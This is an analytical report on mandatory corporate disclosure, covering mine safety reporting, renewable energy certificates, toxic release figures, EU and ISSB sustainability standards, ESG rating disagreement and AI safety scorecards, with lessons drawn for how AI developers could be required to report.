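The mining rule followed an explosion that killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a coal mine in West Virginia, in April 2010. Inspectors had cited the mine for more than 600 safety violations in the previous 18 months, according to State of the Planet, a news site at Columbia University. A senator from West Virginia responded by adding a reporting requirement to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks.

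The duty applies to mine owners that file reports with the SEC. SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) lists what those reports must include: specified violations, orders and citations, the penalties and legal actions that follow, and deaths. Mine owners must also file a separate form, an 8-K, when an inspector issues an "imminent danger order" for a particularly serious hazard. These records were already on the website of the Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal mining inspectorate. The rule therefore comes close to a pure test of the effect of prominence, because it changed only where people could read the records.

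*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners file with the SEC to mines whose owners don't. The study included 151 owners that file, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. At the filing owners' mines, citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13%. Citations were counted per hour because a mine could otherwise look safer just because inspectors spent less time there.

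Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that productivity at these mines also fell by 0.9%. That drop is some evidence that the improvement was real, since a company that only changed its paperwork would have no reason to produce less.

Investors seem to have noticed the safety records once they appeared in securities filings. When a company reported a safety problem in an 8-K as well as on the inspectorate's website, its share price typically fell by 1.4 percentage points more than when the news was only on the website, and mutual funds sold more of its shares. However, *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* found that the market didn't react to coal companies' periodic safety disclosures. Both results could be right, because an 8-K reports one serious event soon after it happens, while a quarterly report lists months of citations together.

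The main doubt about the study is that the Upper Big Branch explosion, rather than the reporting rule, may have caused some of the improvement. Mines tend to become safer after a nearby disaster even without a new reporting rule. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* found that accident rates at mines in the same state were 18% to 80% lower in the second year after a disaster. If the explosion frightened all mine owners equally, the comparison group removes its effect. But if it put more pressure on large, publicly traded companies, through the press or their insurers, the study would overstate the rule's effect.

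### What the figures had in common

All three rules used units that companies didn't invent. A tonne of carbon dioxide is a physical quantity, and inspectors issue citations under the law. Managers could benchmark their plants only because they had a shared unit.

The rules also fixed what each number covered. Mine owners report separately for each mine, using the inspectorate's identification numbers, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins explains. This stops them from hiding a dangerous mine in a company average. The American emissions programme draws equally clear boundaries around each plant, but problems can arise just outside those boundaries, as they did with the power companies' small plants.

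The events were also frequent, with Upper Big Branch receiving more than one citation a day. At a mine with 400 citations a year, an 11% improvement means 44 fewer, while chance alone would typically move the total by about 20. At a mine with four citations a year, the same improvement is less than half a citation, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The number of serious AI incidents at any one developer has so far been much closer to that of the second mine.

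Finally, someone outside the company could check the numbers, though some checks were weaker than others. Inspectors write the mine citations, and accredited verifiers check plant emissions for the EU carbon market. American plants certify their own emissions reports. EPA runs electronic checks on the reports and can impose fines of up to $37,500 a day, but Tomar noted in 2023 that the agency had never taken enforcement action under the reporting programme.

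*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of what large companies say about AI risks, cites the 8% cut in Britain as an example of what compulsory disclosure can achieve. The precedent fits countable commitments, such as outside testing before release, much better than a promise that risk is "sufficiently minimized", which a developer may have to judge only a few times a year. The three experiments also compared companies that had to publish a figure with companies that didn't, so they don't show how well demanding written questions would have worked instead.

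## Figures that improve when practice does not: renewable energy certificates and toxic releases

Independent verifiers checked the plant reports behind the 8% cut in British emissions, but few published figures are checked this way. A company can often improve a figure by choosing a favourable accounting method, revising an estimate or leaving out its worst numbers. Researchers have found all three practices in environmental reports, often in cases where no company broke any rules.

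### Two ways to count emissions from electricity

Electricity from wind farms and coal plants mixes on the grid, so a company can't tell whose power it has used. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used standard for corporate emissions, therefore has two methods for counting emissions from purchased electricity, both described in its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). Under the location-based method, a company multiplies the electricity it used by the average emissions of the local grid. Under the market-based method, it counts the emissions of the electricity it chose to buy.

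A company usually uses renewable energy certificates to prove that it chose renewable electricity. A generator receives one certificate for each megawatt-hour (MWh) of renewable electricity it feeds into the grid, and can sell the certificate separately from the electricity. The buyer can count one MWh of its own consumption as emission-free. In markets with such contracts, companies have to report their emissions both with and without counting them.

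Suppose a bottling company uses 100,000 MWh in 2024 from a grid that emits half a tonne of carbon dioxide per MWh. In 2025 it expands and buys 88,000 certificates from a hydropower dam that has been running since the 1960s.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used (MWh) | 100,000 | 110,000 | +10% |
| Certificates bought | 0 | 88,000 | |
| Location-based emissions (tonnes) | 50,000 | 55,000 | +10% |
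| Market-based emissions (tonnes) | 50,000 | 11,000 | −78% |

The 11,000 tonnes come from the 22,000 MWh without certificates. Strictly, the company should use a dirtier average for these, because other buyers have already claimed much of the clean power, but the current rules allow the grid average where no such figure exists. European certificates cost about €6 each at the end of 2022, according to *Debate over Scope 2 emissions accounting* (2023), a paper by RECS, the certificate industry's association. At that price, the 78% cut costs €528,000, although the dam would have produced the same electricity anyway.

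Suppose the company had instead received its 88,000 certificates from a new wind farm, after signing a 15-year contract that allowed the developer to borrow money and build it. Every number in the table would be practically the same, so neither method distinguishes a company that got a wind farm built from one that bought certificates from an old dam.

### Reported cuts and real ones

In *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (2022), Bjørn, Matthews and colleagues studied 115 companies with emissions targets approved by the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi). From 2015 to 2019, these companies reported a 31% cut in emissions from purchased energy, well above the pace of 4.2 percentage points a year that SBTi treats as the minimum for limiting warming to 1.5°C.

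Of the 115 companies, 89% had used certificates. About two-thirds of the reported cut came from certificates that probably had no effect on renewable electricity generation. Without them, the cut was about 10%, well short of the roughly 17% that four years at the minimum rate would require. Most of that 10% came from the grids becoming cleaner, while the companies had increased their consumption.

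The estimate depends on which certificates count as effective. Bjørn and colleagues counted those that came with power purchase agreements, in which a company commits to buying from a particular generator for ten years or more, because a guaranteed income helps developers raise money. They treated other certificates as ineffective because their prices are generally too low and uncertain to influence investment.

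RECS rejects that distinction. It argues that a generator earns money from a certificate even when it is sold separately from the electricity, and that small companies can't sign ten-year contracts. It also cites a report for the Dutch government that found certificate income affects whether offshore wind projects go ahead without subsidies. But RECS describes this income as almost pure profit that producers can and should invest in new generation, and the owner of an old dam receives that profit whether or not they invest it.

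The association's better argument against relying on location-based figures alone is that a company that pays for a new wind farm would report almost the same emissions as a neighbour that pays for nothing, so it would get no credit for the most useful thing it could do. *Catalyzing System-level Decarbonization* (2025) attributes large benefits for clean energy to market-based accounting, and notes that voluntary purchases had reached 100 gigawatts by 2025. That total doesn't show how much capacity developers would have built anyway. EPA (2025) examined how far voluntary purchases support new projects. Brander (2025), who also worked on the 115-company study, objected that a key input to the EPA work came from research on a different market, where buyers need certificates to comply with the law.

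A later study, *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets* (Bjørn, Lund and Brander, 2025), suggests that stricter rules would affect some companies much more than others. It recalculated the figures of 206 companies, accepting only certificates that met conditions on location, the age of the generator and the type of contract. The combined emissions cut shrank only from 21% to 17%, but the share of companies behind on their targets rose from 28% to 50%. A few companies' progress looked better under the strict rules because they had been replacing doubtful certificates with better ones, which the existing rules do not credit.

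### The argument over hourly matching

Companies can currently match certificates to consumption over a whole year, which creates another gap. A data centre that uses 10 MWh every hour might buy all the output of a solar farm that generates 30 MWh an hour for eight hours a day and nothing for the other sixteen. Both totals come to 240 MWh a day, so the data centre reports zero emissions. But when the farm isn't generating, the data centre takes 160 MWh a day from other power stations, the same amount as the farm's daytime surplus.

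*Certificates without Electrons* (2026) gives the general result. If *ℓ* is the electricity a buyer uses in an hour and *m* is the clean electricity generated for it in that hour, then matching the yearly totals means that

average of (*ℓ* − *m*) in the hours of shortage = average of (*m* − *ℓ*) in the hours of surplus

where each average is taken over the whole year, with every other hour counted as zero. Both sides are above zero unless clean supply covers demand in every hour. The surplus may still replace coal or gas elsewhere at midday, so the solar farm isn't useless, but the data centre hasn't run on clean power alone. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) lists several large operators that report 100% annual matching. Google's hourly score for 2024 was 66%.

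In October 2025 the GHG Protocol proposed that large organisations match certificates to their electricity use hour by hour, and buy them only from generators that could plausibly deliver electricity to them. Most organisations would have been exempt from hourly matching, and a clause would have protected existing long-term contracts. The proposal drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries, and support for hourly matching was low, especially among companies and industry groups. Only 22% of respondents strongly favoured it, according to Trellis, a news site on sustainable business.

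Some objected to the cost and the lack of data, and feared that companies would stop buying clean energy. Others wanted a stricter rule that would count only newer projects. The hourly proposal alone wouldn't have excluded older ones, since a nearby dam from the 1960s can generate power at the right hour. In July 2026 the protocol's standards board asked its working group to develop several market-based approaches. The next public consultation isn't expected before the second quarter of 2027 (Nellissery and Todea, 2026, *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback*).

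The best protection for readers is the requirement to report both figures, which SBTi's *Addressing the challenges of scope 2 emissions reporting* (2022) pointed out in response to the 115-company study. If market-based emissions fall by 78% while location-based emissions rise by 10%, a reader knows to ask where the certificates came from. The location-based figure exposes the problem, but only information about the contracts can show whether the company helped to build any renewable generation.

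### Toxic releases that fell on paper

The US Toxics Release Inventory is a public register in which industrial plants report how much of each listed chemical they release every year. Fung and O'Rourke's *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up* calls it a success and reports that releases of the listed chemicals fell by 45% between 1988 and 1995. Many of the figures the plants report are estimates.

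A factory's estimated emissions can fall even when its actual emissions do not. For example, a hypothetical paint factory uses 200 tonnes of solvent a year and assumes that 10% evaporates, so it reports 20 tonnes. The next year, an engineer decides that 6% is more realistic, and the factory reports 12 tonnes. The new figure may well be more accurate, but the 40% fall comes entirely from the changed assumption.

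In research behind Natan and Miller's *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (1998), the Hampshire Research Institute telephoned plants to find out how much of the reported reductions came from changes in operations and production. Some of the reported reductions did not reflect an actual drop in releases. Production also matters, because a plant that makes half as much will usually release less even if it is no more careful.

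Regulators can also cause reductions that exist only on paper. EPA announced a small fall in toxic pollution for 2004, but its own analysis attributed most of it to new reporting standards for mining, which cut the industry's reported pollution by 14%. Without that change, total releases would have risen slightly, according to the Center for Effective Government's *EPA Releases 2004 Toxic Release Inventory, Draws Questionable Conclusions*. The remedy is to recalculate the earlier year's figure using the new method and publish both results.

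Recalculation doesn't help if the reports are wrong. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared plants' reported emissions with the chemical concentrations measured by EPA's air monitors. Large reported drops in emissions didn't always come with similar drops in the measured concentrations. Monitors also pick up pollution from other sources, so a mismatch doesn't prove that any particular plant's report is false.

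They therefore added a test of the digits, based on Benford's law. In many sets of numbers that range from very small to very large, the share beginning with the digit *d* is:

share = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

About 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. For example, a quantity that grows by a steady percentage has to double to get from 100 to 200 but grow by only 11% to get from 900 to 1,000, so it spends much longer on numbers that begin with 1. Figures that people make up or guess often don't follow this pattern.

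De Marchi and Hamilton expected plants' reports for a chemical to follow the pattern if the monitor readings for that chemical showed a similar decline from low digits to high ones. The reports for lead and nitric acid failed the test, so De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants weren't estimating their emissions of these two heavily regulated chemicals accurately. The test can't distinguish lying from careless rounding, or identify which plants are at fault. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) used the same law and found evidence that reports on lead had become more accurate, so the problem may not have been permanent.

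The check was possible because it used an instrument that the reporting plants didn't control. The closest equivalent for an AI developer's claims about a model is a test that outsiders design and run.

### Publishing the harmless figures

A company can also mislead people with accurate figures by choosing which ones to publish. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*, describe selective disclosure as a form of greenwashing in which a company reports many minor environmental impacts but not the serious ones.

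A draft of the underlying study, Marquis and Toffel's *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, explains how they measured it:

selective disclosure = share of relevant indicators disclosed − share of total damage those indicators cover

In one example, a railway company produces 27 pollutants and publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%. Those 22 cause only 51% of its environmental damage, so its score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A company that published figures for only its few most damaging pollutants would have a negative score.

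The sample covered 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. On average, the scores were slightly below zero, so the typical company wasn't hiding its worst impacts behind its mildest ones. Companies that did more environmental damage had lower scores than cleaner ones, although they had more to hide. Marquis and Toffel attribute this to campaigners and regulators watching heavy polluters more closely, which makes a misleading report riskier.

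Differences between countries give this explanation some support. More environmental groups, or stronger civil liberties and political rights, made no measurable difference to companies' scores in general, but the most damaging companies scored especially low in countries with either. Outside scrutiny seems to have reduced selective disclosure mainly where campaigners had an obvious target and the freedom to criticise it.

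The measure itself could produce part of the pattern. A cement maker that publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions gets a low score because those emissions cause most of its environmental damage. Marquis and Toffel adjusted for industry, which should reduce this problem. Trucost, a data company, estimated the damage figures from each company's revenue and industry, so the figures don't show whether one railway is cleaner than another of the same size. A company that discloses nothing also scores zero, the same as one that discloses everything, though leaving out the companies that disclosed nothing barely changed the results.

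Trucost could tell that figures were missing because it had its own list of the pollutants relevant to each company. If a rule required companies to report against such a list, any reader could spot the gaps. AI has no such agreed list or agreed damage weights. A developer could run 27 tests for dangerous abilities and publish the results of 22, and nobody outside the company would know about the other five.

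### Where Goodhart's law applies

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships in the economy tend to break down once policymakers try to use them for control. The general version, now called Goodhart's law, is that a measure becomes less useful as a measure once it is used as a target. People try to improve the number itself, and economists have modelled how this draws effort away from whatever the number leaves out. AI developers can do this by training a model for the tests it will face.

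Renewable energy certificates fit the law well. Market-based emissions were always a poor guide to whether buying certificates had led to new renewable capacity, but this mattered more once companies had public targets they could meet with certificates. In the 206-company study, purchases more than doubled between the companies' base year, typically 2019, and 2022. Some of these certificates were better, but the number that would fail the stricter conditions also grew. As a result, a fall in a company's market-based emissions became weaker evidence that it was helping to clean up the grid.

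The toxic release figures only partly fit Goodhart's law. Plants had a motive to report low emissions of lead and nitric acid, so the law may explain those anomalies. It doesn't explain the 2004 mining figures, which fell because the reporting standards changed and would have fallen whether or not mines cared about their numbers.

Selective disclosure is mostly a different problem from Goodhart's law, because the railway's 22 published figures can still be good measures of those 22 pollutants. Goodhart's law applies only if readers start judging companies by how many indicators they disclose. The count then becomes a target, and the easiest way to raise it is to publish more harmless figures.

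The distinction affects how to design a metric for AI developers, such as the share of models that outsiders test before release. Reporting the length and scope of each test would expose a developer that reached 100% with one-day tests. If the definition of a model changes, readers need the previous year's share recalculated under the new definition. A better definition won't keep a developer from dropping the figure after a bad year, but a rule that makes reporting compulsory will help.

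## Combining figures and text: the international and European sustainability standards

In 2023 two standard setters tried to combine the benefits of figures and text by requiring companies to publish both. In June the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), a sister body of the board that writes international accounting rules, issued a climate standard called IFRS S2. In July the European Commission adopted the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), which also cover pollution, water, biodiversity, workers and business conduct. Companies have to follow IFRS S2 only where a government or stock exchange requires it. The ESRS are EU law, though the EU cut more than half of their requirements in 2026.

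### What IFRS S2 requires

ISSB's *IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* (2023) keeps the TCFD's four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. It covers all the TCFD's recommendations and adds to them, according to a guide of the same name from ICAEW, an accountants' professional body.

The first three headings mostly call for structured narrative. A company must identify the committee or person who oversees climate risk and state how often they hear about it. It must test its strategy against climate scenarios and disclose which scenarios and assumptions it used. It must also report progress on plans from earlier reports and say whether it has changed how it manages climate risk since last year.

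Under the fourth heading, companies in every industry report on seven categories of metric:

| Category | What the company reports | What it largely decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | Tonnes from its own operations, purchased energy, and suppliers and customers | Inputs and assumptions |
| Transition risk (from new laws, markets or technology) | Amount and percentage of assets or activities vulnerable to it | What counts as vulnerable |
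| Physical risk (from floods, heat and so on) | Amount and percentage of assets or activities vulnerable to it | What counts as vulnerable |
| Opportunities | Amount and percentage of assets or activities aligned with them | What counts as aligned |
| Capital | Amount invested in climate risks and opportunities | Which investments count |
| Internal carbon price | Price per tonne, and how it uses the price | Whether to have one |
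| Executive pay | Percentage linked to climate, and how | Whether to link pay to climate |

Only the emissions figures come with a detailed common method, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. For purchased electricity, a company has to publish the location-based figure and explain any contracts that readers need to know about. The bottling company that bought certificates from an old dam would therefore have to report its 10% rise in emissions and couldn't publish the 78% fall alone.

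The other figures are less comparable than they look. Suppose two chains of shops own 14 warehouses of equal value apiece, each with three in areas where the yearly flood risk is 1% or more. One chain counts all three as vulnerable and reports 21%. The other counts only the one that has flooded in the past decade and reports 7%. The ISSB's *IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures Illustrative Guidance* suggests very different measures of transition risk, such as the percentage of revenue from coal mining and a lender's exposure to carbon-related assets. Each may suit its own industry, but they can't be used to compare a mining company with a bank.

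Industry metrics are meant to help with this, since two banks have more in common than a bank and a mine. A company must disclose some and must "refer to and consider" those in the ISSB's guidance, which draws on standards for 77 industries, but it can conclude that a suggested metric doesn't apply. ISSB (2025) explains that the guidance adds no requirements of its own and that its "metrics" include qualitative information, so an industry metric can be a paragraph of text.

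IFRS S2 also lets text replace some figures. A company can leave out a figure for the financial effects of a climate risk if it can't separate them from other effects, or if the estimate would be too uncertain to be useful. It can also leave out a figure for future effects if it lacks the skills or resources to produce one. It then has to explain why the figure is missing and identify which lines of its accounts the risk is likely to affect. This is a sensible compromise for quantities that nobody can measure well, but it gives a company that would rather not publish a figure several grounds for leaving it out.

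The standards' rules on revisions may be the most useful ones for AI. A company has to disclose and explain any change to its climate targets or to how it measures emissions. An equivalent rule would require an AI developer to disclose and explain every change to its capability thresholds.

### Double materiality and the first European reports

The ISSB's standards use a financial test of materiality, under which information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence investors' decisions. The European standards use double materiality, under which a subject is also material if the company significantly affects people or the environment. A factory that pollutes a river at no cost to itself might have nothing to report under the financial test, but would under the European one. IPE, a news service for pension investors, reports that the Commission kept double materiality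 in 2026 despite pressure to adopt the financial test alone. The European test is the better model for catastrophic AI risk, because most of the people who might be harmed own no shares in the developer.

The first version of the European standards had 1,073 datapoints, each a separate figure or piece of text, according to EFRAG (2025), the non-profit body that drafts the standards for the Commission. Of these, 803 were mandatory for companies to which they were material, and 270 were voluntary. About 71% of the mandatory datapoints required wholly or partly textual answers. Companies with policies, actions or targets on a subject had to meet up to 34 further requirements.

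Large listed companies and other "public interest entities" with more than 500 employees published the first reports in 2025. EFRAG analysed about 650 of them and found significant differences in the level of detail and the methods used. Banks and other financial institutions also reported financial effects differently from other companies. A common list of datapoints had not been enough to make the reports comparable, partly because companies weren't sure what the list meant. They and others sent EFRAG 887 questions between October 2023 and February 2025, and EFRAG estimated that it would need two years to resolve those still open.

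EFRAG also heard that the detailed requirements for text caused unnecessary work and more boilerplate. Many of these opinions came from companies that wanted less work, and EFRAG didn't measure the boilerplate. But the complaint fits what happened when risk sections became compulsory in the United States. A company that has to write something under hundreds of headings will probably write filler where it has little to say. Structured narrative seems to need a short list of questions, each of which deserves a real answer.

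### From 803 mandatory datapoints to 314

In February 2025 the Commission proposed Omnibus I, a package of changes intended to make reporting cheaper and European companies more competitive. It asked EFRAG to remove the least important datapoints and to give figures priority over text. EFRAG delivered its advice that December:

| Datapoints | 2023 standards | EFRAG's revision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
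| Mandatory, wholly or partly text | 572 | 168 | −71% |
| Mandatory, figures | 231 | 146 | −37% |
| All mandatory | 803 | 314 | −61% |
| Voluntary | 270 | 0 | −100% |

Companies now have fewer figures to report, and figures make up a larger share of the list only because EFRAG cut a greater proportion of the text.

The counts are a rough guide to how much information readers lost. For example, EFRAG dropped total greenhouse gas emissions because readers can add up the components themselves. Other deletions removed details that companies had to cover when describing a policy. EFRAG considered moving such details into optional guidance, but decided companies would still treat them as a checklist. Companies can also move material into appendices and add an executive summary, according to Mondaq's *EFRAG delivers simplified ESRS to EU Commission*. This should make long reports easier to read.

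A directive that took effect on 18 March 2026 first restricted the reporting duty to the largest companies. It also removed the Commission's power to adopt standards for particular sectors, as JD Supra's *Simplification of EU Sustainability Legislation* explains, so the EU has given up the industry layer that IFRS S2 relies on. The revised standards followed on 3 July in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026). They entered into force on 10 November and apply to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2027, according to XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law*. For 2026, companies can use either the revised or the old standards, and some of the new exemptions are available under both.

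The figure of 314 is for EFRAG's advice, which the Commission then amended. EFRAG has since drafted a list of datapoints for the adopted version and invited corrections until 23 October 2026, the German standard setter DRSC (2026) reported. According to OneStop ESG, the new count is lower than the earlier estimate, partly because of what the official statistics include. EFRAG estimates that mandatory datapoints fell by a little over 60%, but the exact reduction depends on the counting method.

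### The dispute over the cuts

Companies and business associations wanted EFRAG to cut more datapoints, while campaigners wanted it to restore some, mostly on workers and communities. People on different sides agreed that cutting datapoints wouldn't reduce the work proportionately, since one difficult figure can take longer to produce than ten easy ones.

Companies can leave out some information if collecting it would take undue cost or effort, or if the data are too poor. Investors and other readers told EFRAG that there were too many of these exemptions, that they interacted with each other, and that companies could abuse them because they had no time limit. Some suggested that the exemption for poor data should expire after three to five years.

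The votes on EFRAG's 22-member board show a similar pattern. Seven of the twelve standards, including those on water and biodiversity, passed without a vote against, and only one member voted against the climate standard. The standard on general requirements, which contains the rules on materiality and exemptions, passed by 17 votes to 5, and nine of the 17 had reservations. Members gave several reasons for dissenting, but they evidently found it easier to agree on what companies should measure than on when a company may omit a disclosure.

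EFRAG's cost estimates can't settle the dispute. EFRAG expected companies to save an average of 34% of reporting costs over five years, about €3.7 billion in total, or €4.7 billion including savings among suppliers and other business partners. It assessed the loss to readers mainly in words because that was harder to quantify. The estimates also predate the Commission's amendments, which gave companies more flexibility.

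One amendment gives companies a choice even in their emissions figures. They can now count emissions from the operations they control financially or from those they run. Suppose an oil company runs a refinery that emits 1 million tonnes a year but owns only 20% of it, and another company owns the rest and controls its finances. The oil company counts all 1 million tonnes as its own direct emissions under the second method and none under the first. The Commission wanted to bring the European rules closer to the ISSB's standard, which is similarly flexible. The change makes it easier for a company to report under both, but harder for a reader to compare companies that have made different choices.

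### Who decides what is material

Materiality is the weakest point in this design, because no datapoint is compulsory if the company judges the information immaterial. EFRAG's draft said that companies were not required to report immaterial information, but the Commission strengthened this to "shall not" in the adopted text, with some defined exceptions.

If a chemical company reports nothing about a pollutant, the reader may not know whether the company releases a trivial amount, misjudged the damage, or used the separate right to withhold information whose disclosure could seriously harm its commercial position. In the study of selective disclosure, Trucost had its own list of pollutants, so it could spot the ones a railway company left out. Under the revised European standards, the company's managers draw up the list by assessing which pollutants are material.

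EFRAG's expert group tried to limit this discretion. It recommended that analysts, academics and governments again count as users of the reports, so that companies would have to consider their information needs too. The board refused because it wanted more focused reports. The group also wanted companies to have evidence for concluding that a subject was immaterial, but it recommended putting this in the non-binding explanatory document.

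Some filter is necessary, because without one a software company would have to write about microplastics, and reports would fill up with the boilerplate that EFRAG was trying to remove. But the filter doesn't have to apply to everything. If every company had to publish a short list of figures, including zeros, readers could tell whether a company had no harm to report or had left it out. If the invented AI developer with four models could decide that its fourth was an immaterial update, it could omit that model and report that outsiders had tested every material release. Requiring it to list every release would prevent this.

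### Limited and reasonable assurance

The EU requires an independent check of each sustainability report, at one of two levels. Reasonable assurance resembles an audit of a company's accounts, in which the auditor gathers enough evidence to say that the report is right in all important respects. Limited assurance takes less work, mostly asking questions and checking consistency, and the assurer says only that nothing suggested the report was materially wrong. If a shop chain reports that 40% of its stock is in flood-prone warehouses, a limited check might involve asking staff how they got the figure and comparing it with last year's. For reasonable assurance, the auditor might also visit some of the warehouses and count the stock.

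Omnibus I requires limited assurance and removes the option of requiring reasonable assurance later, as The Brussels Times' *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards* (2026) reports. On 12 November 2026 the Commission began consulting on a draft assurance standard, with responses due by 18 January 2027. By then, companies had been publishing reports under the European standards for more than a year.

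The studies of environmental figures give only indirect evidence on whether assurance improves reports. The doubtful American figures for lead and nitric acid show that unchecked reports can be unreliable, but not that a limited check would have caught the errors. The British and American emissions rules led to cuts of about the same size, although independent verifiers checked only the British plants' reports. Too much else differed between the two programmes to isolate the effect of the checks, and a fall in emissions is weak evidence of whether a report is accurate.

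Assurance can also make reports worse. EU legislators worried that assurers were encouraging companies to report unnecessary information and to spend too much on deciding what was material. Assurers, like the lawyers who advise American companies on their risk sections, have more to fear from a missing item than from an unnecessary one. The rule against immaterial information should reduce this pressure, but it also makes the company's judgement of materiality more important. If an assurer wrongly accepts that a subject is immaterial, the report will contain no figure on it to check.

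## Ratings that add indicators together: ESG scores and AI safety scorecards

A company that follows the European standards can publish hundreds of figures and passages of text, and few investors have time to read them for every company they invest in. Many use a rating instead. Rating agencies combine a company's environmental, social and governance (ESG) record into one score, and researchers and campaigners have built similar scorecards for AI developers. A single score is quick to read, but it depends heavily on what the rater chose to count and how.

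### How far ESG raters agree

ESG raters agree with each other much less than credit rating agencies do. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the scores that six prominent ESG agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings. For governance scores alone, the average was 0.30. Some companies in one agency's top 10% scored below average with another.

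Berg and his co-authors traced the disagreement to three sources. Raters can cover different subjects (scope), use different indicators for the same subject (measurement), or disagree about how much each subject matters (weight). In an invented example, Rater A gives a company 70 and Rater B gives it 38. The table shows, one step at a time, how each source contributes to the difference.

| Step | Calculation | Score |
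|---|---|---|
| Rater A: labour 80, water 60, equal weights | (80 + 60) ÷ 2 | 70 |
| Measurement: B judges labour by court cases instead of staff turnover, and gives it 40 | (40 + 60) ÷ 2 | 50 |
| Scope: B also covers lobbying, and gives it 20 | (40 + 60 + 20) ÷ 3 | 40 |
| Weight: B counts labour as 50%, water as 20% and lobbying as 30% | 20 + 12 + 6 | 38 |

To do this with real ratings, Berg and colleagues collected all 709 indicators behind the six scores and sorted them into 64 categories, such as water or product safety. They averaged each agency's indicators within a category, then estimated the weights that best reproduced its published scores. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%, so agreeing on weights would reduce it very little.

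The split depends partly on how the indicators were sorted. Matching only identical indicators would have left no overlap between agencies, and the whole disagreement would have counted as a difference in scope. But a second set of categories, from an established reporting standard, gave similar results.

Agencies disagreed even about matters of public record. The correlation between their assessments of whether the chief executive also chairs the board was 0.59. An agency that gave a company high marks in one category also tended to give it high marks in the others. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for the company and the category.

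One advantage of adding indicators together is that the total can be more reliable than its parts. Agencies agreed more about environmental conduct as a whole (0.53) than about water (0.36) or energy (0.38), so some of their differences seem to cancel out in the total.

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022) found that ESG raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, including after disclosure became compulsory. A plausible reason is that longer reports give raters more to interpret without an agreed way to interpret it. The study also found that raters disagreed more about outcomes than about policies.

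Raters can also change past scores. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner compared two versions of the historical scores sold by Refinitiv, one of the six agencies, and found that it had rewritten many of them. High scores went with better stock market performance in the rewritten data but not in the original data. Anyone testing whether a rating predicts anything therefore needs the scores as the rater first published them.

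### Four scorecards for AI developers

The narrowest of the AI scorecards covers only safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. Their 65 criteria come from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. They score each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving a commitment worded "we will" a higher score than one worded "we may consider".

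Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it. Overall scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can see exactly where they disagree with a score. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI has continued to update its ratings, most recently in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

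The institute's own AI Safety Index is much broader. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, ranging from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports and model benchmarks, and from a 35-question survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best.

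The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the domains, and kept individual grades confidential. On a scale where A+ is 4.3, Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. Three companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, received an F.

The third scorecard measures openness more than safety. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 100 yes-or-no questions about what each of 13 companies discloses about its leading model. Of these, 34 are about the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 are about the model itself; and 36 are about how people use it. Seven companies submitted reports answering the questions. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent.

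Two members of the team scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, compared with about 57% if each had awarded points at random at the average initial rate. This agreement is better evidence that the questions were clear than that another team would have asked the same ones. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The oldest evidence concerns eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. They searched for evidence in documents that the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Scores averaged 54%, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

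Some of the original wording is hard to score as a yes or no. One indicator is whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, and few companies would say they don't. By contrast, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights. The researchers gave a zero when they found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent security that disclosed nothing about it would also have scored zero.

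### Where the AI scorecards agree

Five companies appear in the three recent scorecards, and four of them also signed the White House commitments.

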